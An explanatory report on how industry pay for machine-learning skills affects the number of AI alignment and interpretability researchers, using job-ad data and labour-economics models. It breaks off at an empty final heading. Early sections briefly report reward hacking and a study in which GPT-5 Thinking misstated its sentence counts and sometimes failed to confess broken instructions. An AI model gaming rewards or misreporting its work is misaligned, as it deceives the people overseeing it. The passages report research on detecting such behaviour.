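# How industry labour demand shapes the supply of alignment and interpretability researchers

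## Who does alignment and interpretability research, and who else wants to hire them

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, the numbers a neural network calculates between receiving a question and producing an answer. Both kinds of work are part of safety research, which also includes tests for dangerous capabilities and related technical work. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online tally of organisations, counts roughly 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time worker or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same amount.

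Most alignment and interpretability researchers write code and run experiments on large models, and many other employers pay for the same skills. That demand could pull people out of safety research. It could also bring people in, if good pay in machine learning (ML) attracts students to the subject and some of them later turn to safety. Which effect is larger depends partly on how similar the jobs are and on when in their careers people choose between them.

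### What the work consists of

Alignment researchers at frontier labs (companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) spend most of their time on experiments. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a researcher who designs experiments, trains models, writes tests for particular failures and helps to move whatever worked into the models the company deploys. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some outputs and so makes them more frequent. One failure they test for is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score through a loophole without doing the task.

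OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report when it has broken instructions. After its normal answer, the model produced a second output listing each instruction the answer should have met and whether it had. A separate model graded this report only for honesty, and the grade did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a failure. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those counts, although the real counts did not match, and then reported that it had broken the instruction. Across tests built to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, and it exposes bad behaviour without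 preventing it.

Most of the hours in a project like that presumably go to work familiar to any ML team, such as building datasets and debugging the grader. The idea of giving honesty its own reward is the part specific to alignment.

Interpretability researchers look inside the same kind of model. In another advertisement, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic compares the work to biology, or to reverse-engineering a computer program. Its team has focused on superposition, a problem that makes it impossible to interpret artificial neurons one at a time. The team therefore looked for ways to break the network's activity into "features", patterns that a person can interpret, and found millions of them in Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. It later joined features into circuits, which trace how one feature leads to another, and used them to study planning and multi-step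 reasoning in another model, Haiku 3.5.

Those results depend on a lot of engineering. The typical projects in Anthropic's job description for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* include building a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of activations (the recorded internal numbers) and spreading a training run over many graphics processors.

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, separates experimental work, in which people train models, from theory, in which they prove theorems or build mathematical frameworks for the behaviour of future systems. Theory has fewer jobs. Theorists with little engineering experience are also less attractive to software companies, so arguments about competition from industry apply much better to experimental researchers.

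### The competing jobs

Applied ML staff build products on models, and MLOps (machine learning operations) staff keep those models running. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 ML engineers who worked on chatbots, autonomous vehicles, finance and other applications for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. The engineers routinely prepared data, experimented, evaluated models while releasing them in stages, and then monitored the models and responded when they failed, which can mean taking turns on call.

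Data engineers and data scientists do related work. The engineers build the pipelines that regularly transform and deliver data, while the scientists explore it, build predictive models and often write reports for a particular business decision. Some companies also have a separate MLOps engineer, who, according to *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024), works with people in every other role to keep the automated pipeline stable. Companies use these titles loosely, and one person may do several of these jobs.

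Demand for people with data and machine learning skills is broad. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu, 2025) analysed 20,662 LinkedIn advertisements from April 2025, and all but 72 were for data scientists, data engineers, data analysts or machine learning engineers. Those advertisements come from one website in one month, but the safety field has several hundred people in total. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) gathered 500 ML advertisements from five continents and sorted the employers into healthcare, finance, industry and technology. It filled fixed quotas by continent, so its sample indicates the range of employers but doesn't measure how many jobs each sector offers.

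### Which skills carry over

Judging by job ads, alignment and interpretability roles require many of the same skills as applied ML jobs. OpenAI wants alignment applicants who have trained, evaluated or debugged large models and who write excellent Python. Anthropic wants its interpretability engineers to have five to ten or more years of experience building software, but only "some experience" of contributing to empirical AI research. For its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role, it wants "some familiarity" with technical safety research and, ideally, experience with computing clusters and large shared codebases. People who fit those descriptions could also take applied ML jobs, and many applied ML engineers could apply for these roles. Interpretability scientists are a partial exception, since Anthropic expects them to have a strong research record (in any field) and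 to have done some interpretability work.

Judgement carries over less well. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed could release a change to a growing share of users and see whether it helped. An interpretability researcher can rarely check an idea so easily. A feature that seems to represent deception may only track the word "lie", and the researcher has to devise an experiment to tell the two apart, because nobody has a set of correct answers about what happens inside the model.

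Choosing which question to research is similarly hard. MATS Research, which runs a safety fellowship (a paid, mentored programme of weeks or months that trains people for safety research), interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects without constant guidance, was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Employers outside safety also pay for research taste, but knowing which safety problem to work on next is of limited use to an employer such as a bank.

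The mix of skills that employers want may be shifting. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS Research that AI had "completely changed" their processes within three years, and the organisations it spoke to expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They expected taste and skill at directing AI systems to become more valuable. These are impressions from interviews, not measurements. If they are right, the skills that safety work most obviously shares with applied ML are losing scarcity value, and a comparison of the two job markets made a few years ago may overstate how interchangeable the workers are now.

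### Who employs safety researchers

The technical list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has about 70 entries. It includes the frontier labs and start-ups such as Goodfire, which sells interpretability, and Lakera and Gray Swan AI, which work on the security of AI systems. Among the nonprofits, METR tests models for dangerous capabilities and Redwood Research works on AI control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is unsafe. The list also includes the British government's AI Security Institute. Much of the rest is university groups, including teams at MIT, Cambridge and Peking University.

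The labs are among the field's main employers, and they also compete with it for engineers. Safety and product work overlap within the labs too. MATS Research found separate tracks there for research roles, which test new safety ideas, and implementation roles, which build those ideas into production systems without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs fill implementation roles largely from their existing engineering staff. An engineer can therefore move between product and safety work without changing employer or applying for an advertised job, and the move will often not appear in outside records.

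### Where people can leave

The first career decision is which degree to take. 80,000 Hours recommends a quantitative subject such as mathematics, computer science or engineering, but most people who choose one will never consider safety research. At this stage, industry pay can only affect the number of potential researchers.

The PhD comes next and takes four to six years. It matters most for people who want to become research leads, who propose projects and set direction. The vast majority of research leads have a PhD, while research contributors, who carry out the work, often don't. A student who drops out for a well-paid engineering job may therefore still become a contributor later, but is less likely to lead a team.

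Third, employers use internships and fellowships to watch a candidate work over an extended period, which according to MATS Research matters more to them than credentials, interviews or even publications. Some employers find the usual three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A fellow who finishes without an offer has a stronger ML record than before and good reason to look at other jobs.

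The first job is the hardest career stage to interpret, because employment records from that year cannot show whether a graduate on a product team will never work on safety or is training to do so. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do experimental safety research to become good software engineers first, usually at a big technology company or a promising start-up, and says that the best way to become a good ML engineer is to work as one.

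When a mid-career researcher leaves for a product role, the field loses more than when a junior one does, because it also loses some of the juniors whom that person would have trained. Organisations told MATS Research that they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, and that each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality suffers. People also enter the field in mid-career. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into safety from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year.

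### Three meanings of "supply"

The supply of safety researchers can mean the number of people able to do the work, the number doing it, or the amount of research made public. Industry demand can push these in different directions. An ML engineer at a hospital group may well be able to do safety research without doing or publishing any. If high salaries double the number of such engineers and none of them changes field, more people are able to do safety research, but the number doing it stays the same.

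When a lab hires a safety researcher from a university, that person still does safety research, perhaps with far more computing power, but may publish less of it. OpenAI expects its alignment researchers to produce publishable work "when results advance the broader science of alignment", which allows some work to stay inside the company. If the researcher does publish less, a study that counts papers would record a loss even though the number of safety researchers hasn't changed.

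Counting publications can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making the field look larger than it is. The confessions project produced a paper, a December 2025 post by OpenAI, and then a third document. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the third, added follow-up results. The second and third could appear without anyone new joining the field.

Headcounts also depend partly on publications. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its estimates on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, with a final intuitive guess. For the labs, it relies on published agendas and results. One reader objected that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the table showed 30. A researcher who stops publishing after joining a lab can disappear from the headcount as well as the publication count, which would make hiring by labs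 look more damaging than it was.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose technology firms recruit professors from some university departments, and those departments publish more alignment papers afterwards. It would be rash to credit the recruitment, because interest in AI was rising everywhere. Difference-in-differences is the standard way to deal with this. It compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. With invented figures for papers per year:

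- Departments that lost a professor: 20 before, 26 after, a change of +6.
- Departments that lost nobody: 18 before, 28 after, a change of +10.

The estimated effect is 6 − 10 = −4 papers a year, even though output rose in both groups. In general, the effect on the affected group is the change in its average minus the change in the comparison group's average (*CausalReasoningBenchmark*, 2026). The groups can start at different levels because subtracting within each group removes any permanent difference between them. Subtracting between the groups then removes any change common to both in that period (*Two-stage differences in differences*, 2022).

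*Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts David Card and Alan Krueger's famous study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared the change in fast-food employment there between February and November with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which they used to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise.

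The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event both groups would have changed by the same amount. But firms probably do not recruit at random. If they pick departments that were already growing faster, and those would have gained 14 papers instead of 10, the true effect in the example is −8, not the estimated −4. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends plotting both groups over time to see whether they were diverging before the event, checking whether that test was strong enough to detect a divergence, and reporting how much the result would change if the assumption failed.

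If high industry pay attracts researchers in every department equally, the subtraction also removes that effect. The method can therefore compare departments that firms hired from with departments they left alone, but it can't show how many people would be doing safety research if the whole AI industry paid less.

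## What economic theory predicts when better-paid work uses the same skills

Predicting how lower pay across the whole AI industry would affect safety research requires a theory of how people choose jobs. Economists mostly use two theories, one based on differences in what people are good at and the other on differences in what they like. Both are needed to explain safety research, because an engineer who turns down a product job for it usually gives up money and presumably gets something in return.

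### Choosing by skill

In *Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings* (1951), A. D. Roy imagined people who can either fish or hunt rabbits. Everyone has some ability at each and takes whichever job would earn them more. Williams points out in *Self-selection* (2015), a set of lecture notes on Roy's model, that this choice makes pay comparisons misleading. The gap between what hunters and fishermen earn combines the gap that would exist if people picked jobs at random with the effect of who chose which job.

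The choice depends on comparative advantage, meaning how much more a person can earn in one job than in the other. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, writes the logarithm of each person's pay in a job as an average for that job, μ, plus a personal part, ε. (With logarithms, small differences are roughly percentages.) If job 1 is product work and job 0 is safety research, a person chooses product work when

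ε₁ − ε₀ ≥ μ₀ − μ₁

Even the world's best interpretability researcher would leave for product work if it paid them more. When average product pay rises by 10%, the people who move are those whose safety jobs had paid up to about 10% more than a product team would have.

Whether the field loses its strong or its weak researchers depends on how strongly ability in safety work correlates with ability in product work, and on which job's pay rises more with talent. If the correlation is weak, each job attracts people who are unusually good at it. The weaker safety researchers are then the ones who move, which raises the average quality of those who stay. But the job advertisements suggest that the correlation is strong. If product pay also varies much more with talent, product work already has most of the strongest people, and a further rise in product pay draws away the best of those still in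 safety. In Autor's version, this happens when the correlation is higher than the ratio of the spread of potential pay in safety to the spread in product work. If potential pay in safety varies half as much as in product work, any correlation above 0.5 is enough.

This bleak result depends on some strong assumptions. *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) shows that most of the model's main implications hold if differences in skill are "log concave", which roughly means that extreme cases are rare. Few hold without such a restriction, which may matter in a field with a few enormous pay packages. Roy also assumes that his hunters care only about income.

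### Choosing by taste

Some people take a safety job at a nonprofit for half of what a product team offers, so they must care about more than income. Economists use the term compensating differential for the pay a worker gives up for a job's other attractions, or demands for its drawbacks. In the simplest version, which *The Compensating Differentials Model* (Taber, 2015) describes as the reverse of Roy's model, workers have identical skills but different tastes.

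The standard treatment of equalizing wage differentials comes from Sherwin Rosen's papers of 1974 and 1986. Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, works through Rosen's example of clean jobs and dirty jobs, where the air is polluted. Each worker has a threshold, the extra pay that would make the dirty job as attractive as the clean one. A worker takes the dirty job if the market pays a premium above that threshold. The share of workers in dirty jobs is therefore the share whose thresholds lie below the premium.

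In this case, product work is the dirty job and safety research is the clean one, so Z is the value a person places on doing safety research. Roy's point that people have different earning power means that the pay given up to do safety research varies from person to person. A person takes safety work if they value it more than the pay they give up, which is the difference between the safety salary and what they would earn in their outside option, the best job they could take instead.

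Good evidence supports the assumption that tastes differ. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would like to work for. Non-pay aspects of jobs accounted for half of the variation in what the same worker would earn at different employers.

How much any one person values a particular feature of a job is hard to infer from salaries. The pay gap between two jobs equals the amount that would leave someone undecided between them, and most people in either job have a clear preference. Someone who would give up $400,000 a year to do safety research, but has to give up only $100,000, looks the same in the pay data as someone who was about to quit.

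The estimates also have a poor record. Brown (1980), in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market*, noted that studies commonly found premiums that had the wrong sign or were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one early study that Williams describes, jobs requiring physical strength generally paid less than desk jobs. The usual explanation is that the data omit ability. Rosen, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012), argued that people who can earn more "spend" some of that earning power on pleasanter work. If a safety nonprofit pays a very strong researcher what an average engineer earns elsewhere, a comparison of average salaries would show no sacrifice, although that researcher may have turned down several times as much.

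Pay comparisons can also exaggerate the sacrifice of working at a nonprofit. Williams recounts Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets's study of why American physicians earned about 32% more than dentists. Four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools, and Friedman and Kuznets concluded that most of the excess came from the medical profession limiting its own numbers. Frontier labs don't license their competitors, but they do hire selectively. If a lab would have rejected a researcher, its salary is not that person's outside option, so they don't give it up by working at a nonprofit.

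### Crowding out and crowding in

Higher pay for product work increases the income that researchers give up by choosing safety, so fewer of the people who are already qualified choose it. This effect is called crowding out. The opposite effect, crowding in, occurs when the same pay draws more people into machine learning and some of them go into safety.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two compare. Suppose 10,000 people are qualified to do safety research, and the most that each would give up to do it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $100,000 a year. In such a distribution most people would give up fairly little and a few would give up a great deal. If g is the pay gap, m is the mean and N is the number of qualified people, then

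number choosing safety = N × exp(−g/m)

At a pay gap of $200,000, 1,353 of the 10,000 people (13.5%) choose safety. When a boom raises the gap to $300,000, only 498 (5.0%) do, so the field loses almost two thirds of its researchers.

If the boom also doubles the pool to 20,000, the number rises to 996, still well below 1,353. The pool has to grow by a factor of 2.72 for the field to break even. In general, crowding in produces a net gain when the pool grows by a factor of more than exp(increase in gap ÷ mean). With this distribution, that factor doesn't depend on the original pool size or the original gap.

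The mean makes a lot of difference:

| Mean amount people would give up | Choose safety at a $200,000 gap | At a $300,000 gap | At $300,000 with twice the pool | Pool growth needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 183 | 25 | 50 | 7.39 times |
| $100,000 | 1,353 | 498 | 996 | 2.72 times |
| $200,000 | 3,679 | 2,231 | 4,463 | 1.65 times |

With the same boom and the same doubling of the pool, the field shrinks by about a quarter in the middle row and grows by about a fifth in the bottom row. Whether industry pay shrinks or enlarges the field therefore depends on how much people care, which theory alone cannot establish.

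The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. An exponential distribution has few people who would give up very large sums. If the share choosing safety instead falls in inverse proportion to the pay gap, 13.5% at $200,000 becomes 9.0% at $300,000. The pool then has to grow only 1.5 times to keep the number of safety researchers constant, and doubling it gives 1,804. A field made up mostly of very committed people would therefore keep more researchers in a boom than the first calculation suggests.

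The weakest assumption is probably that the newcomers have the same tastes as everyone else. People who entered machine learning for the pay are presumably less willing to give it up. If the second 10,000 would give up only $50,000 on average, just 25 of them choose safety at the higher pay gap, and the total is 523 instead of 996. But a boom also puts AI in the news, and people who took up the subject because they were worried about it might be more willing than average to accept a low salary.

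These predictions apply to safety jobs that pay less than product jobs, which are mostly at universities and nonprofits. If a frontier lab pays its safety and product teams on the same scale, there is no pay gap inside the lab, and the number of safety researchers there depends on how many posts the lab creates.

### What extra funding buys

Funders can respond to a boom by paying safety researchers more. How many extra researchers they get depends on the supply elasticity, e, which is the percentage change in the number of workers when pay rises by one percent. Suppose headcount varies as pay to the power e. With L for headcount, w for pay and A for a constant:

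L = A × w^e

payroll = w × L = A × w^(1+e)

If a 1% rise in pay increases headcount by e%, it adds about (1 + e)% to the payroll. A 10% larger payroll therefore raises pay by about 10% ÷ (1 + e) and headcount by about 10% × e/(1 + e). With e = 0.5, pay rises by about 6.7% and headcount by about 3.3%.

If the elasticity of labour supply (e) is 0.5, most of any added payroll goes to people who were already doing the work. A field of 600 researchers, each paid a hypothetical $150,000, has a payroll of $90 million. Spending another $9 million adds about 20 researchers, or $450,000 per extra researcher, which is three times the salary. With e = 2, the same money adds about 40.

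The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the exponential example implies a higher e of 1.5. In that example, a 1% rise on a salary of $150,000 narrows the gap by $1,500, which raises the number choosing safety by 1.5% when the mean is $100,000. A 10% larger payroll then pays for about 6% more people. Changes in government research grants have given economists chances to estimate e in other fields.

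The formula also assumes that employers can hire only by raising pay, and that everyone gets the rise. If qualified people are already waiting for safety jobs at the current salary, a 10% larger payroll can pay for 10% more researchers. Qualified juniors may be waiting for jobs even with the shortage of senior supervisors that organisations described to MATS Research. Extra money might then quickly increase the number of juniors employed, as long as somebody has time to mentor them, but for research leads it would mostly raise pay in the short run.

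### Training lags and the cobweb cycle

The pay gap can widen within months, but the pool of qualified people takes years to grow. The economist Richard Freeman built a model around that delay and applied it to American engineers between 1948 and 1972 in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the cycle with a sudden rise in demand, such as the one caused by the creation of NASA in 1958. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each extra $20,000 of pay eventually attracts another 1,000 engineers, and each extra 1,000 engineers lowers the pay employers will offer by $10,000.

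1. Before the boom, 10,000 engineers earn $200,000 each.
2. Employers suddenly want more of them. Nobody can train an engineer overnight, so pay jumps to $290,000 and employers complain of a shortage.
3. Students see that salary and enrol. Four years later there are 14,500 engineers, and employers will hire them all only at $245,000. Now people talk about a glut.
4. Fewer students enrol. After another four years there are 12,250 engineers, and pay climbs back to $267,500.

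The swings get smaller until the market settles at 13,000 engineers on $260,000. The path looks like a spider's web on a supply and demand diagram, which gives the model its name. Kuehn and Salzman say engineering is prone to these swings because its curriculum is long and rigid, and because firms can't easily find substitutes for the skills, so pay rises sharply while they wait for new graduates.

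In safety research, crowding out comes first because the pay gap widens at once, while the extra graduates arrive years later. Those graduates then help safety research by enlarging the pool and bringing product pay back down. If the doubled pool in the earlier example lowers the gap from $300,000 to $250,000, 1,642 people choose safety, more than before the boom. A researcher who counted safety staff two years into the boom would therefore find that industry demand had shrunk the field, but after eight years might find that it had enlarged it.

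Students in Freeman's model, though, look at today's salary and ignore that everybody else is looking at it too. *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, the National Academies' account of a workshop on the job market for scientists, describes a model by Jaewoo Ryoo and Rosen in which students think ahead. Entry depends on the earnings that students expect over a career, discounted to the present, and on the prospects in other professions. High enrolment in engineering deters freshmen because it means more competition when they graduate. Students who foresaw the $260,000 in the example would enrol in the right numbers straight away, and there would be no glut.

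Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students have some foresight fits the American data reasonably well. Freeman's model, in which students are naive, also fits well. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, a thesis that extended his model to 1986, closely reproduced the enrolment trends from 1948 onwards. It is therefore hard to tell from enrolment figures alone whether students have foresight. But crowding in requires only that students respond to pay, which both models assume, and Ryoo and Rosen found enrolment "remarkably sensitive to career prospects".

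Employers don't have to wait for new graduates. In Bound, Braga and colleagues' model in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, firms can also hire from other technical occupations and from abroad. The National Academy of Engineering argues that temporary visas have cut the supply lag to about a year and made the cycles smaller. Participants in the National Academies' workshop expected longer delays and worse forecasts for people with PhDs. Research grants can also create demand for graduate students that depends little on how many jobs exist for them afterwards.

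When demand for safety researchers rises, supply probably grows quickly for engineers who retrain and slowly for research leads who need a PhD first. If so, a boom could leave the field short of leads long after it has found enough people to run experiments.

Ryoo and Rosen concluded from their result that subsidies to train engineers ahead of demand are misplaced unless policymakers can forecast the market better than the people in it. That is a good argument against a government guessing what employers will want in 2032, but it has less force against a funder who wants research that employers would not pay for anyway.

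### Who chooses the research question

A higher salary may compensate for something unpleasant about the job. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) suggests that in industrial research the unpleasant part is losing control over what to work on.

In their model, a line of research has several stages and earns nothing until the last one succeeds. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which might move the project forward, or an alternative that the scientist may find more interesting. A university lets the scientist choose, and so it needs to pay only R, what the scientist could earn in another profession. A firm insists on the practical strategy. It has to pay

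R + (1 − α) × z

where α is the chance that the scientist would have preferred the practical strategy anyway, and z is the cost, in money, of having to do the other thing. If R is $100,000, α is one half and z is $200,000, the firm pays $200,000.

For a single scientist at the last stage, the firm's higher salary is worth paying when the chance of success times the value of success exceeds z. This is easily true near the end of a project. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. At the tenth stage, a scientist's salary is trivial compared with the drug's value. At the first, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that all the later stages succeed, so success at that stage is worth around $10 million, and it may be better to hire cheaper scientists and accept that they will sometimes stray from the project.

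In this model, a firm that takes over a project too early can make it much less likely to succeed. In a numerical example with eight stages, the best arrangement leaves the first three to universities, and the project has a 7.8% chance of producing anything. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance drops to 4.4%, because the firm pays a higher wage and therefore hires fewer scientists.

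As evidence that scientists value control, Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's estimate of a roughly 20–30% pay difference, based on job offers to new biology PhDs. They think the estimate is too low because Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job. A scientist who would never work for a firm at any salary gets no offers from firms, so doesn't show up in the data.

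If the same holds for AI, part of what a product team pays compensates researchers for doing what the team wants, so the salary gap overstates how much a safety researcher would gain by leaving. But academic freedom may be worth less to someone who can't afford the computing power to use it, and the model doesn't account for equipment that only the firm owns.

When a lab itself wants safety research, it can recruit a university researcher while paying almost no premium for lost control. Customers dislike models that cheat on tasks or ignore instructions, so the lab has commercial reasons to fix both. The work it assigns then overlaps with what an alignment researcher wants to do, so α in the model is close to one.

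A researcher who moves may still end up working on different topics. In an extended version of the model, a scientist who leaves the current line of research sometimes starts a new one. Firms ignore these new lines when they are too far from a payoff to justify industrial salaries. For AI, this suggests that labs would assign people to reward hacking in their current AI models before they paid for alignment theory or for interpretability methods with no obvious use yet.

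Researchers also can't rely on a firm's promise to leave them alone. The paper mentions 3M and Google, which let some employees spend a day a week on their own ideas. But in the model, owners supervise more closely as a project nears its payoff, because more money is at stake. A lab's safety team might therefore have considerable freedom while its work is far from products, and lose some of that freedom once the work becomes commercially useful.

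Aghion and colleagues deliberately left out the traditional argument for public funding, that firms underinvest in research when other people get much of the benefit. For safety research, that argument seems at least as important as theirs. Most of the people who would benefit from preventing a serious AI accident are not an AI lab's customers, so even a lab that wants safety research will probably fund too little of it.

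### Predictions that evidence can test

Several of these arguments lead to claims that data could contradict.

- When industry pay jumps, universities and nonprofits should lose safety researchers faster than labs that pay safety and product staff alike. If departures rise equally at both, or don't rise at all, the pay gap is probably not what moves people.
- Losses should come before gains, with a delay of roughly the length of a degree. If the number of safety researchers climbs as soon as industry pay does, new graduates can't be the reason. New donations or public alarm about AI would be better candidates. This also means that industry pay and safety headcounts rising together in the same boom is weak evidence of crowding in.
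- People who entered machine learning in high-pay years should move into safety at lower rates than earlier entrants did. Equal or higher rates would mean that newcomers care about the work as much as anyone, and that a larger pool helps the field about as much as its size suggests.
- If product work rewards talent more steeply and needs nearly the same abilities, the strongest safety researchers should leave first. The test is whether leavers had better records than their colleagues before they left. If they look average or worse, then either the abilities overlap less than job advertisements suggest or commitment to the work outweighs pay.
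- Larger safety budgets should push up salaries as well as headcount. If headcount grows in step with budgets while pay stays flat, people were queueing for the jobs, and money was the constraint.
- Researchers who move to firms should earn more and shift towards problems closer to products, with a smaller shift for those who join a lab's safety team. In a later paper on mouse genetics, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, derived a similar prediction, that private-sector researchers concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents. If people who join AI firms carry on with the same questions and publish as freely as before, lost control can't explain their higher pay.

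## Job advertisements and pay: what employers seek and offer

Testing most of those predictions requires records of individual careers. Job advertisements are much easier to collect, and they show how many employers want the same skills as safety teams and the pay those employers advertise.

### How large the competing demand is

American employers placed roughly 995,000 advertisements asking for AI skills in 2025, based on figures in *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary by Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements. California had 170,881 of them, or 17.18% of the national total.

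Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field that uses Lightcast's data, breaks the demand down by skill. About 1% of all US job advertisements, or around 385,000 in a year, listed machine learning as a skill. That is more than 600 advertisements for each of the roughly 600 full-time-equivalent safety researchers worldwide.

Safety organisations are therefore too small to affect what an ordinary ML engineer earns, and would hardly affect it even if they all doubled their staff. They have to take the market rate as given, except perhaps for people who could lead research at a frontier lab, because the market for those people is much smaller.

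None of Lightcast's ten groups of AI skills covers alignment or interpretability. The nearest is "AI ethics, governance, and regulations", which appeared in 0.05% of US advertisements, or roughly 19,000, a twentieth of the number for machine learning. Many of the advertisements in this group are probably for compliance jobs, which could include checking a bank's lending model against the law. The group could also miss a lab's advertisement for an interpretability engineer.

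MLOps and data jobs are hard to separate, because Lightcast counts skills and one advertisement can list several. The closest proxies for infrastructure work are the 142,037 AI advertisements that listed Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, and the 197,744 that listed "scalability". For data work, 170,396 listed data analysis and 151,191 listed SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Adding these numbers up would count many jobs twice. Their growth is more informative. Compared with 2013–15, mentions of Amazon Web Services rose almost fifteenfold and scalability more than eightfold, while data analysis roughly tripled and SQL a little more than doubled.

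Safety organisations also need infrastructure engineers. In March 2026, METR advertised for one with at least eight years of experience in cloud infrastructure and listed familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" only as a nice-to-have. Almost any large company that runs models could use the same engineer.

LinkedIn counted 639,000 AI-related job postings in the United States from 2023 to 2025, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. Of these, 75,000 were for AI engineers, who build AI products and fit them into a business. LinkedIn's total for three years is smaller than Lightcast's for one, presumably because Lightcast includes any job that mentions an AI skill, which may cover a marketing manager who has to know ChatGPT. Neither total shows how many jobs a safety researcher would want or could get.

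AI engineer was also the fastest-growing job title among young workers, at a time when overall entry-level hiring was falling. Crowding in depends on what students expect to earn. In August 2026 LinkedIn put the pay in a typical US AI posting at about $177,000, against $80,000 for other jobs. That gap is a strong signal to anyone choosing a degree. A student who switched subjects would probably gain less than the full $97,000, though, since AI jobs probably ask for more education and experience and are concentrated in expensive places.

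### What LinkedIn counted as AI safety

Postings for AI safety jobs rose 91% in the year to autumn 2026, according to LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero. Taken at face value, the increase would suggest that demand for safety researchers was growing at least as fast as demand for people who build AI products.

The figure probably covers far more than research. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Shapero's talk, describes AI safety as a category running from technical researchers to analysts and policy specialists. It gives four examples of pay:

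- a data scientist on a safety team at OpenAI, up to $325,000
- an analyst at Anthropic who enforces its usage rules, including those on child protection, up to $285,000
- a strategist at Google for child and family safety policy, up to $239,000 before bonus and shares
- a programme manager at Meta for integrity, risk and compliance, up to $209,000 before bonus and shares

Of the four example jobs, only data scientist is clearly technical, and even that job might involve mainly measuring how often users break the rules. An interpretability researcher is not an obvious candidate for any of the other three. The reporter may also have chosen the examples, in which case LinkedIn's own category could be narrower than they suggest.

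The 91% rise in safety postings is also hard to interpret without the starting number. If there were 1,000 such postings a year earlier, the rise added 910, which is less than a quarter of one percent of the machine learning advertisements in Lightcast's 2025 data. Postings for "forward-deployed" AI experts, who install AI in customers' businesses, grew faster, by 226%. Many of the engineers who could fill safety jobs could also do this work.

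### What the frontier labs are hiring for

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the labs' open jobs in early March 2026 and compared them with those from a year earlier.

| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market (sales and related work), a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
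| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Most salespeople could not have become alignment researchers, so a lab can grow very fast by hiring them without taking many of the people safety teams want. But the adoption jobs, which include solutions architects and forward-deployed engineers, are technical. Their share rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. An engineer with a few years' experience of large models may well be choosing between an adoption job and one running safety experiments.

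Denain and Hutcheson also found 21 openings in OpenAI's chip project, about 3% of the company's total, which implies roughly 700 openings. On that basis, about 50 were for research of any kind and about 120 were for helping customers adopt AI. They didn't separate safety from other research, so their figures don't show whether the labs' demand for safety researchers was rising.

They also warn that vacancies don't measure current staff, since a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement for a research engineer could lead to ten hires, one, or none.

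This second problem probably makes research's share of hiring look smaller than it is. OpenAI listed 817 jobs in July 2026, with separate advertisements for French-, German- and Portuguese-speaking account associates. Anthropic uses one advertisement for several alignment projects and asks applicants which team they would like to join. METR has merged three kinds of researcher job into one listing. If sales teams advertise each post separately and research teams advertise once for many posts, researchers could make up well over 7% or 12% of the people hired.

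### Between an advertisement and a hire

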